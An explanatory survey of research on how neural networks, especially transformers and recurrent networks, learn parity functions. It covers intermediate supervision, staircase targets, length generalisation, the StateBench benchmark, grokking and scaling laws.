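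Their model is a one-layer transformer. To compute each new value, its attention takes a weighted average of the earlier values, and a fixed function φ then transforms the average. They chose φ so that φ(0) = −1 and φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1. If the average covers just two bits, it is 0 when they differ and ±1 when they are equal, so φ outputs their product. The model can therefore multiply two bits before training, and only has to learn which two earlier positions each step needs.

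The model can provably learn this parity in one gradient step, given slightly more than n² examples and the correct value of every intermediate step.

1. At the start, attention gives every earlier position the same weight.
2. The gradient for the step ab contains the average of the correct value of ab times every pairwise product of earlier values.
3. Only the product of a and b matches the correct value in every example. The other products match about half the time, so they contribute only random error.
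4. The weights on a and b therefore receive a gradient of order 1/n², and with enough examples all the others receive less.
5. One very large step then moves almost all the attention to a and b. The same happens at every other step of the chain at once.

This proof uses teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier values as inputs when it computes each new one during training. Without teacher forcing, the model uses its own earlier outputs, so early mistakes affect everything that follows. Kim and Suzuki proved that learning in this setting takes log₂ k gradient steps, or five for k = 32, with several safeguards. They arrange the chain in levels so that errors pass through only log₂ k stages, and they round the weights to whole numbers after each update. They also run extra random strings through the model. If any output at the previous level is almost always −1 on these strings,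 which is typical of an untrained step, a filter sets all later outputs to zero.

In this second theorem, the model has to generate the chain by itself and the extra strings need no labels, but the loss still compares every step of the chain with its correct value. For training without any intermediate labels, they proved only a negative result, which extends the earlier limits with adversarial errors to fixed training sets when k is proportional to n. The guaranteed gap is small with polynomially many examples. In their comparison, which uses more than n¹¹ examples, the gap can be only a few steps at realistic sizes.

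In experiments, Kim and Suzuki trained models on 100,000 strings of 64 bits, with 8, 16 or 32 relevant bits. With 32 relevant bits, the model that received only the final label stopped improving almost immediately, and extra layers did not help. The model that received intermediate labels without teacher forcing or checks got many of the steps right but never predicted the final parity. With either one added, the model solved the task.

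*Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) extends this approach to other functions that can be computed by repeating a two-bit operation. It covers both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of showing it the correct ones. Writing out intermediate steps also helps transformers with long inputs, for partly different reasons.

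### Revealing part of the solution

Reinforcement learning has trouble with long chains of steps because a model that guesses is almost never right. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* builds such a task from parities. Given 16 input bits, the model must write 16 pairs of bits. The first bit in each pair is the model's free choice, and the second is a check bit, which is the XOR of the previous check bit, the free bit and the matching input bit. A random answer in the right format has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being correct.

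The method, called AdaBack, shows the model the beginning of a correct solution and rewards it for finishing the rest. If only the last pair is missing, a guess is right half the time, so rewards come often. AdaBack reveals less of a solution next time if the model does well on that example, and more if it does badly. The model learns the last step first and works backwards.

A fixed beginning also makes each step simpler, because the model can try both values of the free bit after the same earlier bits. The correct check bit flips with the free bit, which shows that the free bit is relevant and leaves only two of the three relevant bits to find.

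AdaBack uses a complete worked solution for every training example and shows the model less and less of it as the model improves. With AdaBack and 1,024 training examples, Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, learned the task in under 700 iterations. Supervised training followed by ordinary reinforcement learning stayed at a reward of 0.1, the reward for using the right format. A related method that also reveals parts of the solution, but does not adapt to the model's progress, reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations. AdaBack did not help models whose earlier training already covered most of the problem types.

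### A target with simpler parts

The target function itself can also provide the intermediate steps. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, compared a single parity with a sum that leads up to it one bit at a time:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x_k.

A staircase function is a sum of parities in which each term adds one bit to the term before it, as in x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. The first term makes the label correlate with x₁, so a network can find that bit easily. Once some hidden units depend on x₁, the network needs to find only one new bit to learn x₁x₂, and one more for each later term. With 30 inputs and k = 10, a search that adds one bit at a time considers at most 255 candidates. If the label were only the parity of ten bits, there would be about 30 million possible sets of ten to consider.

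Abbe and colleagues trained the same five-layer ReLU network, with the same settings, on a staircase function and on a single parity, both with 30 inputs and k = 10. It learned the staircase almost perfectly but made no progress on the parity. During training on the staircase, the Fourier coefficients of the network's output rose in order, from the one-bit term to the ten-bit term. Abbe and colleagues also proved that a deep network with squaring units, trained one layer at a time, learns staircase functions in polynomial time.

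A target does not need every step of the staircase. In *The merged-staircase property* (2022), each new term can build on all the earlier ones together, as long as it adds at most one new bit. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ qualifies because bits 1 and 2 appear before the last term adds bit 3. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, this condition is necessary and nearly sufficient for learning in about n training steps.

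*SGD learning on neural networks* introduced the leap, which measures how far a target is from this ideal. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any term of the function adds, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The conjecture is that online SGD needs about n^(leap − 1) steps, or about n steps if the leap is 1. The table omits constants and logarithms.

| Target | Leap | Steps | At n = 100 |
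|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | n | 100 |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | n | 100 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 3 | n² | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | n³ | 1,000,000 |

All four targets contain the same parity of four bits. The shorter terms don't help kernel methods, because the longest term alone determines the minimum number of examples or features they need.

The proof of the conjecture covers only a class of functions of Gaussian inputs, learned by networks with smooth activations trained layer by layer. The conjecture excludes a few special choices of coefficients, because some functions with a leap of 1 cannot be learned in about n steps.

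An experiment with ordinary SGD on 100 bits followed the predicted pattern. The target was the sum of x₁ and the parities of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits, so its leap is 5. The network learned the terms in that order, and the loss fell in stages with a plateau before each one. During each plateau, training stays near a saddle point until the network learns the next group of bits. By the conjecture, learning this target takes about 10⁸ steps, while learning the parity of 14 bits alone would take about 10²⁶. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) generalises staircases to targets with several levels, where each new term combines a few earlier ones.

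Leaps also help explain when a curriculum is useful. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi tried theirs on sums of two parities. It helped when the lowest term had five bits and the next added one, but made little difference when the lowest term had two bits, which a network can find without a curriculum, and the next added four.

A parity on biased bits is itself a staircase. For three bits with mean 0.5, let zᵢ = xᵢ − 0.5, so that each zᵢ averages 0. Multiplying out the product gives

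x₁x₂x₃ = 0.125 + 0.25(z₁ + z₂ + z₃) + 0.5(z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₃) + z₁z₂z₃,

which has a leap of 1. The bias supplies the lower terms that a staircase target contains by design, and intermediate labels supply them as separate targets. Clusters keep the parity at three bits but spread it over a million sets of inputs. In each case the learner gains a correlation that a pure parity on uniform, independent bits lacks.

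## Why is parity hard for transformers on long inputs?

The experiments described so far trained and tested networks on strings of the same length. Researchers also use parity to test length generalisation, which is whether a network gives correct answers on inputs longer than any it saw in training. In this version, the label is the parity of the whole string, so the network has no hidden set of bits to find. Transformers usually fail this test, while recurrent networks with a single layer can pass it.

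### A machine with two states

A machine with one bit of memory can compute the parity of a string of any length. It starts in state 0, reads the bits from left to right, switches state at every 1 and keeps its state at every 0. On 10110, its states after each bit are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the last one is the parity. Each new state is the XOR of the old state and the next bit, so the machine uses only the four rows of the XOR table.

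A recurrent network works the same way. It reads one input at a time and uses the same weights at every step to update a hidden state, a list of numbers that serves as its memory. If it learns the four rows from short strings, it can apply them to strings of any length. The best-known recurrent network is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. It uses learned gates to control what stays in its state. In 2023, Delétang and colleagues reported that recurrent networks could extend rules of this kind to longer inputs and that transformers could not.

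Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, compared how much data a six-layer transformer, a one-layer LSTM and a one-layer bilinear network need to learn parity. The bilinear network multiplies its state by a matrix that depends on the current input. The strings ranged in length from two bits up to a maximum. For each setting, they looked for the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs learned the task.

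| Labels | Network | Up to 5 bits | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | Up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final parity only | Transformer | 37 | 549 | failed | failed |
| Final parity only | LSTM | 16 | 21 | 64 | 54 |
| Final parity only | Bilinear | 6 | 27 | 38 | 70 |
| Running parity at each bit | Transformer | 27 | 313 | 2,000 | 11,700 |
| Running parity at each bit | LSTM | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Running parity at each bit | Bilinear | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

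With only the final parity as a label, the transformer failed on strings of up to 20 bits, even when it trained on nearly all of the two million possible strings. The recurrent networks learned parity from fewer than a hundred strings. With the running parity as labels, the recurrent networks needed only one or two long strings, which makes sense because a random 30-bit string contains each row of the XOR table about seven times.

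Ebrahimi and colleagues then tested the networks on strings twice as long as the longest in training. The transformers were at chance in every setting. Recurrent networks trained on the running parity got every string right. When trained only on the final parity, the bilinear network also got every string right after training on mixed lengths. The LSTM got every string right after training on up to 20 bits but was at chance after training on up to 30. A recurrent design therefore makes the general rule easier to find but doesn't guarantee that the network will find it.

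Their explanation is that transformers learn a separate solution for each length. In a related task, adding numbers modulo 5, a transformer that wrote out its steps needed about 3.6 times as many examples to learn all lengths together as separate transformers needed in total to learn one length each. The recurrent networks needed far fewer examples to learn all lengths together than to learn them separately, except when they had to write out the steps after reading the whole input, which requires remembering the entire string.

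Even a nearly correct rule fails on long strings. Suppose a model makes a mistake on one bit in 1,000, at random. Two mistakes cancel, as in the sums of noisy equations described earlier, so the final answer is right whenever the number of mistakes is even. The chance of a correct answer is 94% at 64 bits, 68% at 512 and 50% at 4,096.

### What an attention average loses

A transformer processes all positions at once, and each layer computes attention-weighted averages and transforms them. Because the model has the same number of layers for any input length, it can't make one update per bit on a long string and has to compute the parity in a fixed number of parallel steps.

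Michael Hahn showed in 2020 that the averaging in attention makes parity hard on long inputs. Attention gives each position a score and a weight proportional to the exponential of that score. If all the scores lie between −1 and 1, no bit in a string of n bits can receive more than e²/n, or about 7.4/n, of the total weight. Flipping one bit among 1,000 therefore moves the average by at most about 0.7%, and flipping one among 100,000 moves it by at most about 0.007%. Later layers can magnify this difference only by a limited factor, but every flip changes the correct label. As strings get longer, the model's outputs for even and odd strings move closer together, and its confidence in either label approaches 50%.

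A transformer can still compute parity for strings of any length. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed one that does. In outline, each position p in a string of length n carries its relative position p/n and a sign that shows whether p is even or odd. Attention computes the average of the bits, which is s/n if the string has s ones. The network then finds the position where p/n equals s/n and reads its sign, which shows whether s is even or odd. The margin in favour of the correct answer shrinks as n grows, so Chiang and Cholak restored it with layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values to a standard size.

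Any such solution needs numbers precise enough to tell s/n from (s + 1)/n. This takes about log₂ n bits, or 10 bits for a string of length 1,000 and 16 for one of length 64,000. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) collects and extends the formal results. In the standard theoretical models, a transformer whose numbers have a fixed number of bits can't compute parity at all lengths. An idealised transformer whose precision grows with log n can do it in eight layers, by counting the ones and taking the remainder after division by 2.

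*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that if two fixed-precision transformers agree on all strings up to a certain length, they also agree on all longer strings. Enough data on short strings therefore guarantees length generalisation for any rule such a transformer can compute. Fixed-precision transformers can't compute parity, so no amount of data on short strings gives the same guarantee for it.

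Even when a solution exists, training may not reach it. Hahn and Mark Rofin showed in 2024 that transformers whose output depends on many input bits lie in very steep parts of the loss landscape, where small changes to the weights ruin the solution. For example, a string of 1,000 bits has an average of 0.500 with 500 ones and 0.501 with 501. The later layers must output "even" for the first and "odd" for the second, so an error of 0.0005 in the average leaves the network halfway between the two answers. This is consistent with the nearly flat regions described earlier, because the loss can be flat almost everywhere and still fall steeply close to a solution.

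Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, built a transformer solution to parity by hand. Its attention gives each of the k relevant positions a weight of about 1/k, and 4(k + 1) ReLU units then turn the average into the parity by storing the right answer for each possible count of ones. They proved that the sharpness (total curvature) of the loss at this solution grows at most in proportion to k³. Small transformers they trained on sums of parities reached solutions about a hundred times less sharp than the handmade one. But training converged only when each parity had at most five bits, and it took many times longer at five bits than at fewer.

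### Writing out the running parity

A language model can write out the running parity after each bit instead of computing the parity in one pass. Each step is then the XOR of only two bits, however long the string is. Intermediate labels similarly make parities over hidden subsets easier to learn.

Lintilhac and Shaikh used their sharpness results to compare the two approaches. Let T be the length of the string, m the number of training examples and Σ a measure of how much the loss varies between inputs. Their upper bounds on the error have the form

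- with written steps: 4T · e^(−m/8Σ²) · e^(B(2))
- in a single pass: 4 · e^(−m/8Σ²) · e^(B(T)),

where B(k) combines the sharpness and the weight size needed for a parity of k bits. B(T) grows faster than in proportion to T, so the single-pass bound grows exponentially with length. The bound with written steps grows only linearly, if one ignores some terms in B(2) that also depend on T. Both bounds assume an idealised learner that finds a solution at least as flat, and with weights at least as small, as the handmade one. As upper bounds, they explain why writing out steps could help but don't prove that a single pass must fail.

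Writing out steps helps transformers far more at the lengths they trained on than at longer ones. In experiments by Ebrahimi and colleagues, a transformer that wrote out the running parity after the string learned lengths up to 20 from 744 strings, while one trained only on final labels failed with two million. At twice the training length, the transformer that wrote out the running parity performed at chance.

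Parity is probably hard for transformers on long inputs because each step has to find the right bit in the input as well as compute an XOR. Copying a string requires the same search without the XOR, and current models have trouble with it. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested frontier models on binary strings of 128 to about 4,000 symbols, and every model's accuracy fell as the strings got longer. The models did especially badly on strings with many repeated sections, where it is easy to lose track of the position.

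Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, removed the search. They presented parity as a story about people flipping a coin, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, in several ways. In their own method, the model reads the story in short chunks. After each chunk, a small added decoder writes the coin's current state, such as "tails", and the model adds a compressed version of that note to the next chunk. The model therefore carries the state forward as it reads, as a recurrent network does.

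Every version reached 100% accuracy on stories of the lengths used in training. The table shows accuracy on longer stories, with up to 100 flips, where guessing would score 50%.

| Most flips in training | Answer only | Written steps after the story | Notes while reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 12% | 98% |
| 20 | 58% | 38% | 99% |
| 40 | 60% | 64% | 100% |

The models that wrote their steps after the story scored below 50% in two of the three cases, possibly because many of their chains broke down before reaching an answer. The notes worked much better, but they need training data that marks where in the story each state becomes known, which is simple for a coin and harder for ordinary text.

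### Repeating the same layers

Another remedy is to let the depth of the transformer grow with the input. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can take more steps on longer strings without extra weights. Fan and colleagues (2025) set the number of loops equal to the input length and found that these models generalized to longer inputs better than ordinary transformers on parity and binary addition.

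Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, examined the internal workings of models with this design. Their tasks also apply a list of operations to a running state, though none of them is parity. The models were trained on inputs of up to 12 tokens, with labels only for the final answer. They found that the position where the model gives its answer holds the current state, and that its attention moves along the input by one token per loop. Each loop thus applies one operation, much as the two-state machine does. The intermediate states could still be read perfectly at length 15. On much longer inputs, the internal signal that marks the next token faded, and the model rarely corrected its errors.

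The number of loops also has to be chosen. Fan and colleagues assumed that it was known in advance, as Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*. For parity, one can count the bits, but the number of steps in an ordinary question is rarely obvious. Running too many loops can also make a correct answer wrong.

*PAR* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addressed both the fading signal and the stopping problem. They converted Qwen2.5-0.5B into a looped model and trained it to track five items in five boxes, where each move swaps two items or does nothing. They trained the output of loop k to match the arrangement after k moves. After each loop, they rescaled the model's state to the size it had after the first loop.

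The model trained on at most 32 moves but still gave the complete arrangement correctly 95.5% of the time at 512 moves. The same base model scored 0.8% when it wrote out its steps, which matches guessing among the 120 possible arrangements. In a related test, the model without the rescaling failed at little more than twice the training length. Wang and colleagues also trained the model to signal when it had finished. It scored 92.9% at 512 moves with that signal, compared with 93.2% when it received the correct number of loops.

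The task contains parity if a 1 stands for a swap and a 0 for a move that does nothing. Each swap turns an even rearrangement into an odd one or the reverse, so the final arrangement shows whether the number of swaps was odd. Whenever the model gets the full arrangement right, it also gets the parity of the swaps right, so its accuracy on that 512-bit parity is at least 95.5%.

A learned stopping signal may not always be necessary. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, studied stopping rules on modular arithmetic, parity and two large looped language models. Simple rules, such as stopping when the model's confidence passes a threshold, often matched or outperformed a trained stopping mechanism.

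### Linear recurrent networks and the number −1

Recurrent networks such as the LSTM handle parity well, but they train slowly on long texts because each step depends on the result of the one before. Linear recurrent networks reduce this problem because each input multiplies the state by a matrix, and a computer can multiply many of these matrices together in parallel.

A linear recurrent network can compute parity in the ±1 form with a single number as its state. The number starts at 1, and the network multiplies it by −1 for every 1 in the string and by 1 for every 0. The factor −1 is an eigenvalue, a number by which a matrix scales the state in some direction. Some linear recurrent networks allow only eigenvalues between 0 and 1. On a string of ones, such a network repeatedly multiplies its state by the same matrix. Each part of the state either stays the same or shrinks steadily, so the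 state settles and can't keep alternating between even and odd. Grazzi and colleagues proved in 2025 that no linear recurrent network with only nonnegative eigenvalues can compute parity in exact arithmetic. They solved this by allowing eigenvalues between −1 and 1.

Computers don't use exact arithmetic, however. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* shows that rounding can let a network with nonnegative eigenvalues compute parity after all. The network is a Gated DeltaNet (GDN), a linear recurrent network that some recent language models combine with attention. For every 1 in the string, it multiplies a state of two numbers by the matrix

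(1/25) · [16 12; 12 9],

whose eigenvalues are 1 and 0. For every 0 it leaves the state unchanged. The format stores only whole multiples of 1/25 and rounds after each multiplication. Counting in units of 1/25, start with the state (9, 8).

1. The first entry becomes 16 · 9/25 + 12 · 8/25 = 5.76 + 3.84, which rounds to 6 + 4 = 10. The second becomes 12 · 9/25 + 9 · 8/25 = 4.32 + 2.88, which rounds to 4 + 3 = 7. The new state is (10, 7).
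2. The next 1 gives 6.4 + 3.36, which rounds to 6 + 3 = 9, and 4.8 + 2.52, which rounds to 5 + 3 = 8. The state is (9, 8) again.

The state switches between the two pairs at every 1, and the difference between its entries (1 or 3) gives the parity. Without rounding, the state would move to (9.6, 7.2) after the first 1 and stay there.

The researchers found these numbers with help from two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They also showed that a network does not need rounding if it multiplies its state by two matrices per input. Each matrix has only nonnegative eigenvalues, but their product moves the state through a cycle of six positions, and the position indicates whether the number of ones is even or odd.

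The rounding example proves that a solution exists in one particular number format, but not that training finds such solutions. However, the same researchers trained networks with nonnegative eigenvalues on tasks of this type, and the networks generalised to much longer inputs.

### StateBench

Those tests are part of StateBench, a benchmark the same researchers built for state tracking, the ability to follow values that change over a long input. Each problem has 2 to 16 variables and a list of updates, and the model must give the final values. The problems have four levels of difficulty, which correspond to different kinds of assignment in a computer program.

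| Level | What an update does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | sets a value that never changes | let x = 4 |
| aperiodic | overwrites a variable with a new value | x = 2 |
| soluble | changes a variable relative to its current value | x = x + 5 |
| general finite | copies or swaps variables | swap x and y |

Parity belongs to the soluble level. Its update is x = x + bit, modulo 2, so x returns to its starting value after two ones. The soluble problems in StateBench use additions modulo larger numbers and several variables, so they test the same ability as parity, but their inputs are not bit strings.

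The levels also differ in sensitivity, the share of steps at which changing a variable could alter the final result. The median sensitivity is 0.08 for aperiodic problems and 0.76 for soluble ones, and parity's sensitivity is always 1. High sensitivity also occurs outside artificial puzzles. Among short Python programs from CruxEval, a test of code understanding, many had very high sensitivity and many others very low.

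They trained models of 275 million parameters on problems with 8 to 256 updates and tested them on problems with up to 64,000. On the first three levels, GDNs generalised perfectly, with or without negative eigenvalues, and hybrids of GDN and attention generalised nearly perfectly. Transformers did not generalise fully on any of the four levels. Without position information, they got worse as soon as the problems exceeded the training length. With rotary position embeddings, which encode the distance between positions, their performance held up until about ten times that length.

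Negative eigenvalues mattered only at the general finite level. There, GDNs that had them generalised to about ten times the training length, while GDNs without them failed immediately beyond it. Transformers didn't fully learn that level even at the training lengths. Presenting the problems in order of sensitivity, a curriculum similar to those that help with sparse parities, helped one type of transformer only slightly and the other models hardly at all.

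### Parity in current language models

General-purpose language models are not trained specifically on parity, so their results also depend on how they approach the problem. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, asked models whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The open-weight Qwen3 models scored near chance when they had to answer directly and did much better when they could reason in writing first.

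They also trained small probes to predict the final answer from a model's internal activations while it reasoned. The probes did no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, when their confidence in the right answer rose above 90%. The model apparently relies on the written count, much as the two-state machine relies on its state, rather than computing the parity in advance and then writing a justification.

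The StateBench researchers tested four models released in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four did well on the two easier levels at every length. On the soluble and general finite levels, accuracy fell as inputs got longer and reached chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read. A rough estimate from the benchmark's longest problems puts 10,000 tokens at almost a thousand updates. No model, open or proprietary, reliably solved even the soluble level.

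The researchers describe these as reasoning models but don't report how much reasoning each was allowed or whether it could run code. Both matter a great deal for parity. A model that can run code can count the ones in a string of any length with one line, provided it copies the string into the program correctly. A model that reasons in writing needs at least one correct step per bit, so a limit on its reasoning also limits how long a string it can handle this way.

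## What are parity tasks used to measure now?

Researchers now use parity tasks mostly to study training, rather than to produce a network that computes parity. They know the correct answer for every input and which k of the n bits determine it, so they can check whether a network succeeded and whether it relies on the right bits.

Researchers can also set the difficulty. Raising n adds candidate sets to search through, and raising k makes the training signal much weaker. A network that uses only some of the k bits does no better than chance, so one that scores clearly above 50% on new random strings must be using all of them. Natural datasets rarely allow such a firm conclusion. For instance, a network can classify photographs of cows quite well by detecting grass.

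### Grokking on a fixed training set

Grokking is the long delay between fitting the training examples and getting new ones right. It requires a fixed training set, because a network that sees fresh examples at every step has nothing to memorise.

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) examined the internal workings of networks during this delay. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units on 1,000 strings of 40 bits, using SGD with weight decay. Three of the bits determined the label.

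To find out which neurons mattered, they removed neurons one at a time, starting with those that had the smallest input weights, and recorded the smallest number that could still reproduce all of the full network's predictions. Before the jump in test accuracy, the predictions depended on a large part of the layer. Afterwards, six neurons were enough in three of the five runs and eight in the other two. For most of the delay, the input weights of these neurons were no larger than those of the rest. Shortly before the jump, they began to grow rapidly, while most of the others shrank.

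Merrill and colleagues describe this as a competition between two subnetworks. A dense one fits the training examples and controls the output at first, and a sparse one that computes the parity later takes over. The sparse one probably works by detecting patterns of bits, although the only evidence for this is its number of neurons. A network can compute the parity of three bits with eight neurons, one for each possible pattern, and Merrill and colleagues also constructed a variant with six. A network that counts the ones instead can do it with four, but none of the runs ended with four.

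Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, also used 40 bits with three relevant ones, but divided the network differently. They separated the final layer, called the readout, from the earlier layers, which produce the representation. To judge the representation by itself, they projected it onto random directions and measured how few were enough for a flat boundary to separate the two labels. They also fitted a new readout to it at each stage and compared its accuracy with the network's.

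The representation improved gradually from early in training, but the readout learned faster and fitted the training examples before the representation was good enough for new ones. Chou and colleagues found that feature learning happened slowly during the delay, contrary to an earlier explanation that networks start in the kernel regime and switch to feature learning only when grokking begins. This agrees with the hidden progress that Barak and colleagues measured on fresh examples. The measurements by Chou's group also cast doubt on a well-known case of grokking on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, where the delay came from unusual training settings that made the representation worse in the early epochs.

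Weight decay has a large effect on when grokking happens. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) tested when it matters during the delay before generalization. They saved the complete state of a run at many points, restarted from each one with stronger or weaker weight decay for a short period, and then restored the original value. For each branch, they measured how much earlier or later the network learned to label new examples. They created 239,260 branches from 24 runs on sparse parity and 46 on two other tasks.

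Early in the delay, the size of the change in weight decay had no consistent relation to the shift in when the network generalised. Later, while test accuracy was still at chance, the stronger the temporary weight decay, the sooner the network generalised. These later branches also ended close to the original run's solution, in that moving in a straight line between the two sets of weights hardly raised the test loss. An early disturbance can thus change which solution the network reaches, while a late one mainly affects the timing. Lin and Wang analysed only runs with a clear plateau and a fairly sharp rise, so their results don't show how common this pattern is.

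### Optimisers that shorten the delay

Because the delay is easy to measure, sparse parity has become a test for new training methods. In *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, Pasand and Dohmatob (2025) attribute the delay to the network learning at uneven speeds. The gradient of a hidden layer is a table with one row per neuron and one column per input. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits this table into separate directions, each with its own size. Ordinary training moves quickly along the large directions and slowly along the small ones. Their method keeps the directions but gives them all the same size, then switches back to ordinary training once accuracy on a separate validation set is high enough.

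On the first problem below, the exact decomposition made each epoch take about five times as long. Pasand and Dohmatob therefore also tried an approximate version that keeps only a chosen number of directions, called the rank, and a simpler method, column normalisation, which divides each column of the gradient by its length. All the networks had one hidden layer of 50 or 100 ReLU units and trained on batches of 32. The table shows the epochs and seconds each method needed to reach 95% accuracy on new strings.

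| n, k | Plain SGD | Exact SVD | Rank 40 | Rank 30 | Column normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400, 2 | 7,873 (409 s) | 109 (28 s) | 42 (9 s) | 424 (71 s) | 520 (40 s) |
| 100, 3 | 1,784 (89 s) | 115 (36 s) | 180 (40 s) | 76 (14 s) | 120 (9 s) |
| 50, 4 | 5,273 (253 s) | 254 (51 s) | not reached | 176 (28 s) | not reached |

The exact version needed 72, 16 and 21 times fewer epochs than plain SGD, but its running time was only 14, 2.5 and 5 times shorter. The learning rate differed between the three problems, so the rows don't show how training time depends on k.

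*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) compares three methods for shortening grokking, the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing, on XOR, sparse parity, modular addition and handwritten digits. Grokfast amplifies the slowly changing part of the gradient, OrthoGrad changes the gradient to prevent the network from lowering the loss in trivial ways, and GrokAlign aims to start feature learning sooner. GrokAlign shortened the delay the most, measured in epochs over several random starts. Since a method can need fewer epochs but take longer per epoch, this doesn't establish which is fastest in practice.

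Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, changed the network instead of the optimiser. The problem was the same size as Merrill and colleagues', with 40 bits, three relevant bits and 1,000 training strings, and Leon ran each setting 20 times. The plain network reached perfect accuracy on the training set by epoch 70 and on the test set by epoch 137. With seven added mechanisms modelled on the brain, it did so by epochs 16 and 18.

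Two of the seven produced most of the gain. "Structural plasticity" keeps only the largest 35% of the input weights and updates the selection every ten epochs. "Homeostasis" makes a neuron harder to activate if it responds to more than 12% of the examples, and easier if it responds to fewer. Together they reached perfect test accuracy at epoch 22, while structural plasticity alone took 43 epochs and homeostasis alone took 69. Removing most of the weights suits a task in which 37 of the 40 inputs are irrelevant, so the benefit may be smaller where most inputs matter.

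In some extra tests, Leon found that Adam generally did worse than SGD, and some of these networks did not generalise within the time allowed. Leon considers these tests too limited to support a conclusion about optimisers.

### Sudden skills and smooth averages

Language models' average error falls smoothly as they get larger and train on more data, but some individual abilities seem to appear suddenly at a certain size. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network's knowledge consists of many separate skills, each either learned or not, and that networks learn the most frequently used ones first. The smooth curve could then be the sum of many sudden improvements.

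"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" uses a dataset called multitask sparse parity to show that a smooth power law in the loss can come from averaging over many tasks that are each learned abruptly. Each input has 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 is 1, and its position selects one of 500 tasks. Each task has a hidden set of three bits among the remaining 100, and the label is the parity of those three bits. Task i appears with probability proportional to 1/i^1.4, so the 100th task is about 630 times rarer than the first.

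The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 ReLU units, and the fixed training sets had 10,000 to 5 million examples. On each parity, the loss stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. The networks generally learned the common parities first, and the average loss over all 500 parities fell smoothly.

A short calculation predicts the shape of the average.

1. Suppose each task takes up the same number of parameters. A network with ten times as many parameters then learns ten times as many tasks.
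2. The remaining loss is proportional to how often the unlearned tasks appear. If the network has learned the first m tasks, the sum of 1/i^1.4 over the rest shrinks roughly as 1/m^0.4.
3. Ten times the parameters therefore divides the remaining loss by 10^0.4, or about 2.5.
4. For data, suppose each task needs a fixed number of its own examples. With D examples in total, the number of learned tasks grows as D^(1/1.4), so ten times the data divides the remaining loss by only about 1.9.

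The measured curves roughly followed these predictions, although the results for network size were noisier than those for data. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) uses the same dataset and also describes a separate sharp transition for each parity. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) tested the exponents more closely by varying the settings of Adam. For the task frequencies above, Michaud and colleagues predict an exponent of 0.29 for training time, and no setting matched this exactly. A rival "domino" model, in which the network starts on one skill when it finishes another, predicts 0.4. With the best settings, the loss fell at a rate between the two predictions.

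Language models only partly fit the idea that smooth improvement comes from many sudden steps. Michaud and colleagues measured how well the Pythia models, which come in different sizes, predicted individual words and word fragments. For some, the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, but for most it fell over several sizes. They suggest that the predictions that improved over several sizes depend on several skills at once. The parity dataset shows that sudden steps can add up to a smooth curve, but not that language models improve this way.

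The same dataset can also test tools for looking inside networks. Networks often store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. This is called superposition, and it makes single neurons hard to interpret. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) introduced a way to count the features.

One method of counting the features a layer uses starts by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the layer's activity using a few features at a time from a longer list. The method then computes each feature's share of the total activity and takes the exponential of the entropy of these shares, which measures how evenly they are spread. Four equally active features count as 4, but if one has 97% of the activity and the others 1% each, the count is about 1.2.

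Multitask sparse parity has a known limit on the number of meaningful features. Bereska and colleagues used three tasks of four bits each and increased the autoencoder's list of available features from half the number of neurons to sixteen times the number of neurons. The measured number of features levelled off when the autoencoder was under enough pressure to use few of them. Under weak pressure it kept growing, which means the autoencoder was splitting real features into artificial pieces.

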